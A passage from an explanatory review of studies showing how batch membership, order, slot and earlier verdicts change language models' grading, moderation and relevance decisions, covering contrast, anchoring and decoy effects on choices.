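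| Part | Calculation | Points | Share of the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 13.5 − 12.0 | 1.5 | 11% |
| Slot | 13.5 − 12.2 | 1.3 | 10% |
| Order and interaction | 12.0 + 12.2 − 13.5 | 10.7 | 79% |

The remaining condition separates the effect of order from that of interaction by keeping an item in its slot and reordering its neighbours. It changed 8.0% of the decisions on the five items that stayed in place. This understates the effect of order because the first slot, where the model has not yet written any other verdict, made up a fifth of the measurements but holds only one item in 25. Over all models on harm and grading, 4.0% of decisions in the first slot changed, compared with 9.9 to 11.8% in the other four slots measured. After Xie and Alanwar corrected for the first slot's overrepresentation, order accounted for 69% of Qwen3-4B's flips on grading, and the interaction for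 roughly a tenth.

Giving an item new neighbours changed 12.2% of decisions, but putting the same neighbours in a different order would have changed about 9% anyway. Most of the 12.2% is therefore not an effect of the new neighbours themselves.

The pattern was similar across the five models on harm and grading. Order accounted for 62 to 80% of the flips, the slot for 5 to 17%, and membership for 0 to 14% (mean 8%).

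The content of the neighbours may matter more than these shares suggest. Suppose a brilliant answer lowers the grade of whichever answer comes directly after it. That effect requires the brilliant answer to be in the batch, but any given answer comes directly after it in only a few of the possible arrangements, so the decomposition counts most of the effect under order. Membership's main effect includes only what remains after averaging over all arrangements of the batch.

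The batches were also random, so two sets of 24 student answers would usually contain a similar mix of good and bad ones. Batches from a strong class and a weak class would differ much more, and the experiment does not show how large an effect the other answers in the batch would have in that case.

Search systems often create such uneven batches by putting the retriever's best 20 candidates in one prompt, the next 20 in another, and so on. When Frohmann and colleagues instead assigned candidates to the prompts in turn, nDCG@10 rose by 0.052. This gain was several times the difference between their five trained scorers, but assigning candidates this way did not make the sets of retained documents measurably more stable.

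### Why small shifts in scores flip many decisions

Xie and Alanwar also report shares on a second scale, which comes from a *threshold model*. In this model, each item has an unobserved score, equal to its own average plus a shift that depends on its context, and the decision is "yes" when the score is above a cut-off. The shares look quite different on this scale. For Qwen3-4B on grading, membership accounts for 20% instead of 11%, and the slot for 18% instead of about 10%.

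Let D be the share of all the variance in these scores that comes from the context. If the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, the share of decisions that flip between two random contexts is

flip rate = arccos(1 − D) / π ≈ √(2D) / π.

A context that contributes 1% of the variance therefore flips 4.5% of the decisions. Raising its share to 4% only doubles the flips, to 9.0%, and raising it to 10% brings them to 14.4%.

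The square root appears because variance measures squared distance. If the context contributes 1% of the variance, it typically moves a score by a tenth of the overall spread. Only items within about that distance of the cut-off can flip, and their number grows in proportion to the distance. Fewer items lie near a cut-off far from the median, so fewer flip. If only one item in ten passes, the same small variance causes a little under half as many flips as it would with a cut-off at the median.

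The scores can't be observed, so the researchers used the decisions to estimate how strongly scores in the two contexts were correlated. For each condition, they counted how many items received two yeses, two noes or one of each, and found the correlation that would best explain those counts. One minus this correlation measures how much the scores differ between the two contexts, as a share of their variance. For Qwen3-4B on grading, the full context contributed about 10% of the variance, so a fairly small effect on scores flipped 13.5% of decisions. Across all five models on harm and grading, the context contributed 6 to 24%.

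The square root also explains why the shares of flips differ from the shares of variance. If flips grow with the square root of the variance, a share of flips must be squared to give a share of variance. Reordering a batch produced 89% as many flips as a new partition did (12.0/13.5). Squared, this is 79% of the variance, which leaves 21% for membership. The same calculation for the slot gives 1 − (12.2/13.5)², or 18%. These rough figures are within about a percentage point of those Xie and Alanwar obtained from the full model.

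Keeping the same items together but letting their order vary would avoid about 11% of the flips. According to the threshold model, if order and slot were averaged out completely, membership's share of the variance would still make two batches disagree on 6.3% of the answers (interval 3.8 to 8.2%). When order and slot also vary, membership adds only 1.5 points because they already flip many of the borderline items that membership would flip alone.

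Across the ten combinations of model and task, order's share on the score scale ranged from 42 to 69%, the slot's from 9 to 32% and membership's from 1 to 25%. Unlike the division of flips, these figures depend on the threshold model.

Xie and Alanwar tested the model on patterns that they had not used to fit it. It predicted the share of items with mixed decisions over six batches with an average error of 0.4 points, but its predictions over fifteen batches were 1.8 points too low. They think this may be because context matters more for some items than for others, while the model assumes that it contributes the same variance to all of them. The estimated size of the context's effect also depends on the cut-off, and on harm it varied by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8.

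### Why accuracy hides the flips

A developer would normally test batch grading by comparing its results with human labels. Pipal and colleagues did this for tweets and found that most models' accuracy was stable up to batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 percentage points at any batch size. But accuracy can stay stable even when individual decisions change.

Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers in two different partitions and makes 250 errors each time. If 180 of the errors are the same, then 70 answers are wrong only in the first partition and 70 only in the second. The model's decision flips on 140 answers, or 14%, but its accuracy is 75% both times. In general, the flip rate equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items that are wrong both times. With the error rates in Xie and Alanwar's experiment, which ranged from 20 to 38%, identical accuracy would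 be possible with no flips or with flips on 41 to 74% of the items.

Their main measure of quality was AUROC, the probability that a random positive item receives a higher level than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. On the harm task, a positive item is a comment that people rated as hate speech. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Judging items in batches instead of one at a time changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010 on the harm and grading tasks. For Qwen3-4B on the grading task, AUROC rose from 0.796 to 0.805, although 15.7% of the model's decisions in a batch differed from its decisions on the same answers graded alone.

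AUROC changes little because most of the pairs it compares have scores that are far apart. A small random shift in scores reverses few of these pairs, and some reversals correct a pair that was wrongly ordered. In the threshold model, the drop in AUROC is proportional to the variance that the context adds, while the share of decisions that flip is proportional to the square root of that variance. With an AUROC of 0.80, a context that contributes 10% of the variance among items with the same label lowers AUROC by only about 0.012. The same context flips around 14% of decisions if the cut-off is near the middle of those items' scores.

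AUROC also doesn't depend on the cut-off. On harm, Gemma-4 put 49% of the comments at level 2 or higher when it graded them alone, but only 31% when it graded them in batches. Its AUROC still rose from 0.827 to 0.835. A moderation team that relied on AUROC would approve the switch to batches and then flag far fewer comments.

The larger models had a higher AUROC on harm when they graded comments in batches than when they graded them alone, by 0.011 to 0.057. This was largely because AUROC gives only half credit for a tie between a positive and a negative item. The models put 36 to 52% of comments at level 3 when grading them alone, but spread them over more levels in batches. However, 8.4 to 14.6% of their decisions on harm changed when the comments were split into batches differently. Someone choosing a method by its AUROC on labelled data would therefore have chosen batches, even though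 many comments got a different result in a different batch.

### Why star ratings are nearly immune

In the researchers' main comparison, a new partition changed only 2.9 to 3.9% of the decisions on Yelp reviews, 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points more than the largest baseline. The models gave 16 to 21% of the reviews a different number of stars, but 76 to 83% of these changes were between adjacent ratings on the same side of the cut-off.

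The task is also easy. AUROC was 0.96 for all five models, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for single-item grading on the other two tasks. Most customers make it clear whether they liked the restaurant, so few reviews are borderline between three and four stars. When the models graded reviews one at a time, they gave only 1.4 to 4.7% of them a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of receiving at least four stars.

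How many decisions change also depends on the cut-off. For every model, the context affected the scores least at the line between three and four stars. If a system instead selected only five-star reviews, 5.5 to 6.8% of its decisions would change between partitions.

Before running the experiment, Xie and Alanwar set a condition for calling the effect general. On both grading and stars, at least three models had to exceed the largest baseline by 2 points or more, even at the lower end of the 95% interval. All five models passed this threshold on grading and none did on stars, so Xie and Alanwar limit their claim to tasks with real ambiguity.

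A model's confidence in a single-item verdict predicts flips less reliably than the difficulty of the task does. On harm and grading, items with a "yes" probability between 0.1 and 0.9 flipped between partitions 14 to 38% of the time, but items outside that range, on which the model seemed sure, still flipped 6 to 21% of the time. Sending only the uncertain items to a separate prompt would therefore miss many flips.

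### How firm is the evidence for membership?

Xie and Alanwar had also required membership's share of the score variance at a fixed slot to be clearly above zero on at least two tasks and for at least three models. By the measure they had chosen in advance, the share was 22 to 44%, and every combination of task and model passed. However, that measure subtracts the effect of order, and it gave too much weight to the first slot, where verdicts are unusually stable. It therefore understated the effect of order and overstated that of membership.

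With the slots weighted correctly, the share fell to between 10 and 30%. It was clearly above zero in only four of the ten combinations of model and task, and on both tasks for only one model, so the result did not meet the criterion. When the researchers added other items that happened to keep their slots, the share was 12 to 35% and three models passed. They call the result borderline.

Two other results are hard to explain by order and slot alone. The first is that some items got the same decision in two arrangements of one batch and the opposite decision in two arrangements of another. A real effect of batch membership would produce this pattern, though chance can too. When Qwen3-4B graded answers, the pattern occurred for 3.4% of them. The threshold model predicts 3.4% with a membership effect and 2.1% without one. In all ten combinations, the pattern was more common than the threshold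 model predicts without a membership effect.

The second result comes from a follow-up designed to test majority votes, in which the models graded every batch of two partitions in nine different orders. The main effect of membership, which does not depend on the disputed slots, accounted for 11 to 22% of the score variance and was clearly above zero in all ten combinations. It added only 0.8 to 1.6 points to the flip rate, so the effect is small when batches are random.

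For three of the four larger models, order and slot again accounted for most of the difference in scores. Xie and Alanwar could not split the effect into components for the fourth, Gemma-4-31B. Its verdicts varied so little that the estimate for one component was clearly negative, which is impossible for a share of variance.

All nine models are open-weight, and the researchers warn that proprietary models may be more or less sensitive. They tested three tasks in English, with one prompt template and one rewording of it, and every answer was a single list of verdicts. The only closed model in their work moderates comments on Chinese videos, 16 at a time. Grouping the comments by topic instead of file order changed 6.7% of its decisions on one test set and 8.7% on another. Rewording the rubric changed nearly as many, 5.8% and 7.1%, so the evidence that grouping matters more than wording is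 weak for this model.

### Relevance judgements and literature screening

Huang and colleagues did a similar analysis for search, dividing the variance in a model's relevance judgements into parts due to sampling, order and the composition of the batch. Composition accounted for about 9%, close to the mean of 8% that Xie and Alanwar found for decisions.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because Huang and colleagues' total includes variation from random sampling, which Xie and Alanwar removed by always taking the most probable token. Both studies still found that composition has its own effect and that this effect is a small part of the total. Because they used different tasks, the result is less likely to be specific to grading student answers.

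A third study measures this influence less directly but on a more consequential task. In a systematic review, researchers gather every study on a question, starting with hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts that they have to include or exclude. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5-mini on this task for five software engineering reviews. The models judged all 6,642 studies twice, once with one study per prompt and once in batches of 20.

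Llama changed 5.6 to 26.7% of its decisions between the two formats, depending on the review, and GPT-5-mini changed 1.3 to 14.0%. The table shows the net change, in percentage points, in the share of studies each model included. It also shows the change in Llama's F2 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall but penalises missed studies more than false alarms.

| Share of studies that were relevant | Llama: net change | GPT-5-mini: net change | Llama: change in F2 |
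|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 | −0.092 |
| 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 | +0.096 |
| 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.034 |
| 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 | +0.043 |
| 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 | −0.101 |

The second row is another case in which an overall score hides what happened to individual items. Llama's F2 rose from 0.37 to 0.46, even though 85 decisions changed from right to wrong and only 29 changed from wrong to right. F2 rose because it gives so much weight to finding relevant studies, and the batches helped Llama find more of them.

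Llama included more studies with batching than without it when relevant studies were rare, and far fewer when they made up half of the total. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of each batch. Their design cannot confirm this, and only one of the five reviews was nearly balanced. GPT-5-mini also became stricter on that review, but its decisions did not shift in a consistent direction on the others.

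The researchers also added a sentence to the prompt stating the true share of relevant studies. This changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions in batches, so the flips between formats are unlikely to be noise. It changed 0.9 to 9.3% of GPT-5-mini's decisions in batches, not far below the effect of batching itself. Much of that model's instability may therefore be a general sensitivity to the prompt.

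Hida and colleagues' flip rates compare the model's decision on a study graded alone with its decision on the same study in one batch, so they combine two effects. Being in *any* batch may make the model stricter or more lenient, and the particular neighbours, slot and order may also affect its decision. The first effect probably dominated on the balanced review, where Llama changed its decision on about 80 of the 300 studies, about 78 of them from "include" to "exclude". If the flips had depended mainly on each study's neighbours, more of them should have gone the other way. Grading the same studies in a second random partition would have separated the two effects, but they used only one arrangement.

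## In which direction do neighbours push a score, and by what route?

A flip rate counts rises and falls alike, so it doesn't show which way neighbours push a score. If strong neighbours always lowered scores, a teacher could predict which students would be hurt by being graded in a strong batch. In random batches, models don't all shift in the same direction. In a separate sample of 2,000 comments, Xie and Alanwar found that Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments aimed at a racial group when it graded them alone and 35% when it graded them in batches, while GLM-4's rate rose from 49% to 55%. Random batches are so alike that finding a direction requires choosing neighbours by quality.

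### Two opposite predictions

Psychologists have found two effects in human judges that would push a score in opposite directions. The first is contrast. In 1965, Allen Parducci proposed the *range-frequency model*, in which people rate an item relative to the others they see. The rating combines the item's place between the worst and the best item with the share of the other items that it beats:

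rating = w · (x − min)/(max − min) + (1 − w) · (number of items below x)/(n − 1),

where x is the item's quality, n is the number of items and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an essay is worth 60 points and w is one half. Among essays worth 0, 20, 30, 40 and 100, its rating is ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.8 = 0.7. Among essays worth 0, 70, 80, 90 and 100, it is ½ · 0.6 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.4. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues found the same direction in people who judge search results. Assessors who began with documents of low relevance rated later documents more highly than those who began with better ones.

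The second effect is anchoring, a shift towards a number that the judge has already seen. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Shokouhi and colleagues found in 2015 that search assessors anchor too. A high score for the first document tended to raise the score of the second.

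In batch grading, a strong neighbour can push the next answer's grade in opposite directions at once. Its text may make the next answer look worse, while the high grade the model has just given it may pull the next grade up. An experiment that changes the neighbour's text and grade together measures only the net effect.

### The same documents after strong or irrelevant ones

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, ran such an experiment on four models that are now old. They used ten queries from a web search test collection in which people had graded passages from 0 to 3. In each of 20 trials per query, they drew several target passages with a human grade of 2 and made two batches, one with grade 3 passages in front of the targets and one with grade 0 passages in front. The targets and their positions were the same in both batches, and the model scored every passage.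 Scholer and colleagues call the effect in people *threshold priming*, after the idea that early documents set the threshold for later ones.

The table gives the targets' average score after strong passages minus their average after irrelevant ones, over all ten queries. A negative number indicates a contrast effect.

| Model | 4 passages, then 4 targets | 4 passages, then 8 targets | 8 passages, then 8 targets |
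|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.49 | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| GPT-4o | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.77 |
| LLaMa2-13B | −0.39 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| LLaMa2-70B | −0.39 | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The effect could be large on a single query. For a query about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-3.5 gave the targets an average score of 0.61 after eight strong passages and 1.84 after eight irrelevant ones.

LLaMa2-70B is an exception to the contrast effect, which the paper's abstract describes as holding for every model and batch length. With four passages and eight targets, the model showed no significant difference, and with eight of each it scored the targets slightly higher after strong passages. This reversal is weak evidence of anchoring, because the p-value was 0.049 and this was one of twelve such comparisons. The direction also varied by query, with targets scoring significantly higher after strong passages on five queries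 and significantly lower on two. These per-query results are less certain than their p-values suggest, because the trials reused passages. For the query about exons, for example, 20 trials drew 160 targets from only 15 passages of grade 2.

The experiment never had the model score the targets alone, so it can't show whether strong passages lowered the scores, irrelevant ones raised them, or both.

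In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by giving the model a personality. Ten prompts each told the model to imitate a person high or low on one of five personality traits. They tested GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models on 49 newer queries (39 elsewhere in the paper), with ten trials per query. Two target grades (1 or 2, assigned by humans) and four combinations of batch lengths made eight set-ups.

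The low-neuroticism prompt narrowed the gap between the two conditions in six of the eight set-ups for each model. The high-agreeableness prompt narrowed it in all eight for both Llama models and in none for GPT-3.5. But prompts for opposite traits often had the same effect, so the trait itself is probably not the cause. With the smaller Llama model, for example, the high-neuroticism prompt narrowed the gap in all eight set-ups and the low-neuroticism prompt narrowed it in six.

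The follow-up reveals little about whether neighbours raise or lower a score. It counts the set-ups in which the absolute gap shrank, but reports neither the size of the gap nor which condition had the higher scores. A model that gave every passage a 2 would have no gap, and the researchers did not check whether the scores stayed accurate.

### A score that the judge has already seen

Anchoring is easier to study without neighbours in the prompt. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) gave judges an earlier score for the text they were about to grade. This happens in practice when a program sends a rejected draft back for revision and then asks for a new score.

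They used 20 fixed texts, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Eight models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. One version of the prompt contained no history, one noted that the text was a revision, and one added an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, so it carried no information about the text. Each model scored each text 100 times per version at each of four temperature settings, which control how random the output is. The table compares the version with a prior score to the version without history.

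| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, but only barely for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. Anchoring would explain the fall, but so would a general tendency to mark rejected drafts down. The experiment cannot rule out that tendency because it included no high prior scores.

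If the model anchors on a prior score, a prior score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts. A piece of creative writing averaged 5.00 without history, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score, and the size of the prior score made almost no difference. On a summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point of the prior score, as anchoring predicts. An instruction to disregard the history removed this slope, but the history still lowered the summary's average score by 0.46. The effect therefore seems to come partly from the prior score's value and partly from the mere presence of a rejected attempt.

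A second test, with labels instead of scores, gives better evidence of direction. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 219 messages that a company's classifier had correctly labelled as drifting from the approved campaign or as prohibited, where the third possible label was compliant. For each message, they showed GPT-4.1 one of the two wrong labels as the earlier verdict. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. The share of answers that matched the displayed wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, while the share of all other wrong answers barely changed, from 12.3% to 12.8%. This is anchoring, because general confusion or severity would not specifically favour the displayed label.

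The same effect can preserve an existing mistake. On 222 other messages that the classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without history, but 11.3% of the time when it was shown the wrong label.

In these tests, the earlier verdict concerned the same item, so a model had more reason to copy it than it would in a batch, where the earlier verdicts concern other items.

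### Verdicts on other items in earlier turns

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested how earlier verdicts on other items affect a model's judgement of a new one, in conversations with one item per turn. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether code was ready for production, whether a comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items alone and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items. Temkit wrote the earlier answers so that they were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. The models judged each item ten times in each condition.

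The answers in the history were correct, so a history with mostly "no" answers also contained mostly bad code or unhealthy meals. After such a history, contrast predicts more "yes" answers and anchoring predicts more "no" answers.

Across 84,088 calls, the most common answer to an item with history differed from the answer without it in 15.3% of comparisons. On average, the effect was as large after five turns as after fifty.

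Temkit concludes that verdicts move towards the history and, overall, towards "no", but its formula implies something different. The bias score is the change in the share of "no" answers for two of the histories, but the change in the share of "yes" answers for the third. The results below convert all three to "yes" answers.

| History | Bias score in the paper | Change in "yes" answers, in points |
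|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 |
| Half and half | −0.101 | +10.1 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 |

Other results in the paper support this reading. Two small models tested on code gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 to 0.14 without history and a higher probability after every history tested. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five harsh comments in all ten runs when it saw them alone, and approved them in all ten after a history of mostly "no".

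On this reading, any history of judgements made the models more lenient, and a history of rejected items made them the most lenient. The six-point difference between the first and last rows is consistent with a contrast effect. It is only an average over twelve models and three tasks, but it does not support the idea that a run of "no" answers makes the next "no" more likely.

Most of the leniency came from the earlier judgements rather than the length of the conversation. On the code items, 50 balanced judgements raised GPT-4.1 Nano's "yes" answers by 30 points, while 50 trivia questions raised them by 5. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 45 and 18.

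Temkit also placed five skewed turns among 45 balanced ones, at the start, at the end or spread out, and found a shift of 36 to 39 points each time. A balanced history alone had already shifted the same two models by 30 and 45 points, an average of about 38, so this result does not establish that five skewed turns are enough to cause the effect.

### Editing one generation to separate texts from verdicts

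In Temkit's histories and in Chen and colleagues' batches, good items came with good verdicts. To separate the text channel from the verdict channel, Xie and Alanwar edited batches while the model was grading them. They used 200 target items per task and placed each one thirteenth and last in a batch of 25. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model grades batch A, and the researchers stop it just before it writes the target's grade.
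2. They replace the grades written so far with grades that the model gave in batch B, which contains the same target and other neighbours. The texts stay those of batch A.
3. They start again from the original, keep the grades of batch A and replace the neighbours' texts with those of batch B.
4. They replace both.

After each edit, they read the model's probabilities for the target's next digit and checked whether the yes-or-no decision changed. With no edit, this procedure reproduced 97.8 to 99.5% of the original grades on harm and grading, so recomputing the probabilities adds little noise. The table shows the percentage of decisions that each edit changed.

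| Model | Harm: verdicts | Harm: texts | Harm: both | Grading: verdicts | Grading: texts | Grading: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11 | 13 | 9 | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 17 | 10 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemma-4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Granite | 16 | 17 | 16 | 18 | 26 | 22 |
| GLM-4 | 23 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 26 | 14 |

Swapping the verdicts changed 7 to 23% of decisions and swapping the texts changed 9 to 26%, so neither channel clearly dominates.

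The effect of the model's own earlier grades depends on what the grades are and where they appear. Shuffling them changed 5 to 19% of decisions, while replacing them with the grades the same neighbours received when graded alone changed only 2 to 12%.

Neighbours' text can also affect a verdict without any influence from earlier verdicts. The closed model that moderates Chinese video comments bases each verdict on the shared text rather than writing a list of verdicts in order. Grading 16 comments per request instead of one still changed 9.2% of its decisions on one test set and 10.7% on another, compared with 1.7% and 1.5% between repeated runs of the same batches.

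### Which way do earlier verdicts push?

Xie and Alanwar report how many decisions each edit changed, but not in which direction. Some of the totals are large enough that we can infer part of the answer. When Qwen3-4B judges comments in batches, it flags about 60% of them as harmful. When the researchers set every earlier verdict to "safe", 62% of its decisions changed. Only about 40% of the comments had been unflagged, so at least about 22% of the decisions must have changed from flagged to unflagged, towards the earlier verdicts.

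The same arithmetic applies in the other direction to Gemma-4, which flags 31% of comments in batches. Setting every earlier verdict to the highest level of harm changed 54% of its decisions, so at least 23% must have switched from unflagged to flagged. Both calculations depend on the 200 targets resembling the rest of the sample.

A model is unlikely to write a long run of identical verdicts itself, and Xie and Alanwar do not base their conclusions on these edits. A milder edit, which lowered each earlier grade by one level, gave a similar result and changed 54% of Granite's decisions on student answers. Granite grades 59% of the answers CORRECT in batches, so at most 41% could have risen to CORRECT and at least 13% must have fallen. For these models, the verdict channel seems to work by anchoring.

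But the verdicts may need real texts beside them to have much effect. For Qwen3-4B on harm, replacing each neighbour's text with a dash changed 15% of decisions, and also setting the verdicts to "safe" changed 13%. Decisions under these two edited prompts can therefore differ in at most 28% of cases, whereas setting the verdicts to "safe" with the texts in place changed 62%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures are at most 22% and 69%. For the other models, the two figures are too close to show this clearly.

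A possible explanation is that the model treats each neighbour and its verdict as an example of how strictly to apply the scale. A verdict of "safe" suggests a lenient scale when it appears beside an insult, but gives no indication of strictness when it appears beside a dash.

### Why the two channels do not add up

Replacing both texts and verdicts changed fewer decisions than the sum of the separate edits in all ten combinations of model and task, and fewer than either edit alone in seven. If texts and verdicts had separate effects, the two changes should have combined. Counts of changed decisions are only a rough guide, because two edits can flip the same decision or cancel each other, so Xie and Alanwar also compared probabilities.

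Let p(A, B) be the probability of a "yes" for the target when the texts come from batch A and the earlier verdicts from batch B. The interaction is

J = p(B, B) − p(B, A) − p(A, B) + p(A, A).

Suppose the probability starts at 0.40, replacing only the texts raises it to 0.50, and replacing only the verdicts raises it to 0.60. If the effects of the two channels are additive, replacing both raises it to 0.70, and J is zero.

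At the other extreme, the four probabilities could be unrelated, as if each came from a new batch. If each has variance σ², J has variance 4σ² and the change from one edit, such as p(B, A) − p(A, A), has variance 2σ², so the mean square of J is twice that of a single change. Xie and Alanwar found a ratio close to two in nine of the ten combinations, so replacing only the texts or only the verdicts disturbs the probability almost as much as drawing a new batch.

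A floor near 0 or a ceiling near 1 cannot explain this. Suppose the natural combinations give p(A, A) = 0.95 and p(B, B) = 0.90, and the mixed ones give p(B, A) = 0.60 and p(A, B) = 0.55. Switching from A's texts to B's then lowers the probability if the verdicts come from A and raises it if they come from B. Separate effects could not produce this reversal on any scale, because switching texts would have to change the probability in the same direction with either set of verdicts.

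This pattern, with a gap of more than 0.2, appeared in 349 of 3,991 cases. Numerical noise can explain about 60 of them, or 115 on a pessimistic estimate. In 95% of the cases, the mixed combinations had probabilities closer to one half. Mismatched texts and verdicts therefore make the model less certain, but the decisions themselves showed the pattern in only 1.8% of all cases.

This limits what the editing experiment can establish. Changing one channel always creates a mismatch that an ordinary batch would not have, so part of the 7 to 23% and the 9 to 26% may be a reaction to the mismatch. The texts and the verdicts also have no fixed shares of the influence.

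### Can contrast and anchoring both be right?

Contrast and anchoring can both occur if they mostly come from different parts of the prompt. Neighbours' texts would produce contrast, and verdicts already in the prompt would produce anchoring. The verdicts would matter most when they are surprising given the texts they accompany, because only then do they indicate an unusually strict or lenient scale.

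This would fit most of the results. In Chen and colleagues' batches, strong passages presumably received high scores, as expected, and contrast prevailed. The correct answers in Temkit's histories were also expected, and the difference between histories again pointed towards contrast. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed the model scores that were mostly too low for decent texts, and its new scores fell. Xie and Alanwar edited the neighbours' verdicts so that they no longer suited the neighbours, and many decisions followed the edited verdicts.

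The explanation is still a guess. The four studies used different models, tasks and prompt formats, and the prior scores in Kapetanovic and colleagues' study were for the item being graded. No study has combined strong and weak neighbours with high and low verdicts and recorded which way the target's score moved. The explanation also doesn't account for LLaMa2-70B, whose contrast effect disappeared when the batch got longer.

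A fixed correction, such as adding half a point to every answer that follows strong ones, would therefore be unsafe. It would have roughly suited GPT-4o in 2024, but it would have made LLaMa2-70B's scores with eight passages and eight targets less comparable.

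## Can an added option reverse the preference between two others?

If a strong added option lowers the scores of A and B by the same amount, A still beats B. The preference can reverse only when the added option affects one score more than the other. Economists and psychologists have studied such reversals in people since the 1950s, and researchers have recently repeated several of their tests on language models.

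### Luce's choice rule

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the preference between two options to stay the same when a third joins or leaves the list. For a chooser that gives probabilities, the usual version is about odds. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that each option i has a fixed positive strength vᵢ, and that the probability of choosing it from a set S is

P(i | S) = vᵢ / (the sum of vⱼ over every option j in S).

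Suppose A, B and C have strengths of 6, 3 and 1.

| Options | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | P(A)/P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | 2 |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 |

C takes a tenth of the choices from A and B in proportion to their strengths, so A remains twice as likely to be chosen as B.

Researchers usually measure the balance by its log-odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), in units called nats. Even odds are 0 nats and odds of two to one are 0.69. Under Luce's rule, adding C leaves the log-odds unchanged. Any shift violates the rule, but the preference reverses only if the log-odds cross zero. For example, a shift of 0.3 nats towards B reverses a 55% preference for A by lowering it to 48%, but lowers a 67% preference only to 60%.

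### What decoys and copies test

A decoy is worse in every respect than one option, the *target*, but not than the other, the *competitor*. Under Luce's rule, adding a decoy should take a few choices from both. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people chose the target more often when a decoy was present, a result called the attraction effect. The effect also violates *regularity*, a weaker requirement than Luce's rule, under which adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) notes that later research has raised doubts about how widely the effect holds in people.

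A simple scoring rule can produce it. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) shows that adding up an option's ranks on fixed attributes is enough. Take three nurses with the following years of experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 6 |
| Competitor | 6 | 3 |
| Decoy | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a recruiter gives a candidate one point for each rival beaten on patient care and 1.5 points for each rival beaten on clinical decision-making. Without the decoy, the competitor wins by 1.5 to 1. With the decoy, the target beats two rivals on patient care and one on clinical decision-making, scoring 3.5, while the competitor scores 3. The preference reverses even though neither candidate has changed. A recruiter who instead added up the years with the same weights would prefer the competitor both times, by 12 to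 10.5.

Suppose a chooser picks A 40% of the time and B 60%, and someone then lists B twice. Luce's rule gives A 25% and each copy of B 37.5%, so A loses more than a third of its share to an option that was already there. Gérard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960 with two recordings of the same piece of music, and later writers retold it with a red bus and a blue bus. A chooser who treats the copies as one option would keep A at 40% and give each copy 30%. This breaks Luce's rule, because the odds of A against each copy are double the original odds of A against B. A also becomes the most likely single option.

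Adding a decoy therefore helps the option it resembles (the attraction effect), while adding a copy takes choices away from the original.

### Decoys in shopping and hiring

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, had models choose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each described by a price and a quality rating. They tested the models with two products and again with a decoy added, using every order of the options. Their bias score is the share of choices that went to the target with the decoy, minus the share without it.

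| Model | More expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002, tuned to follow instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003, also tuned on human feedback | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5, the tuned version | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the tuned version | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4, with one example in the prompt | +0.38 | +0.05 |

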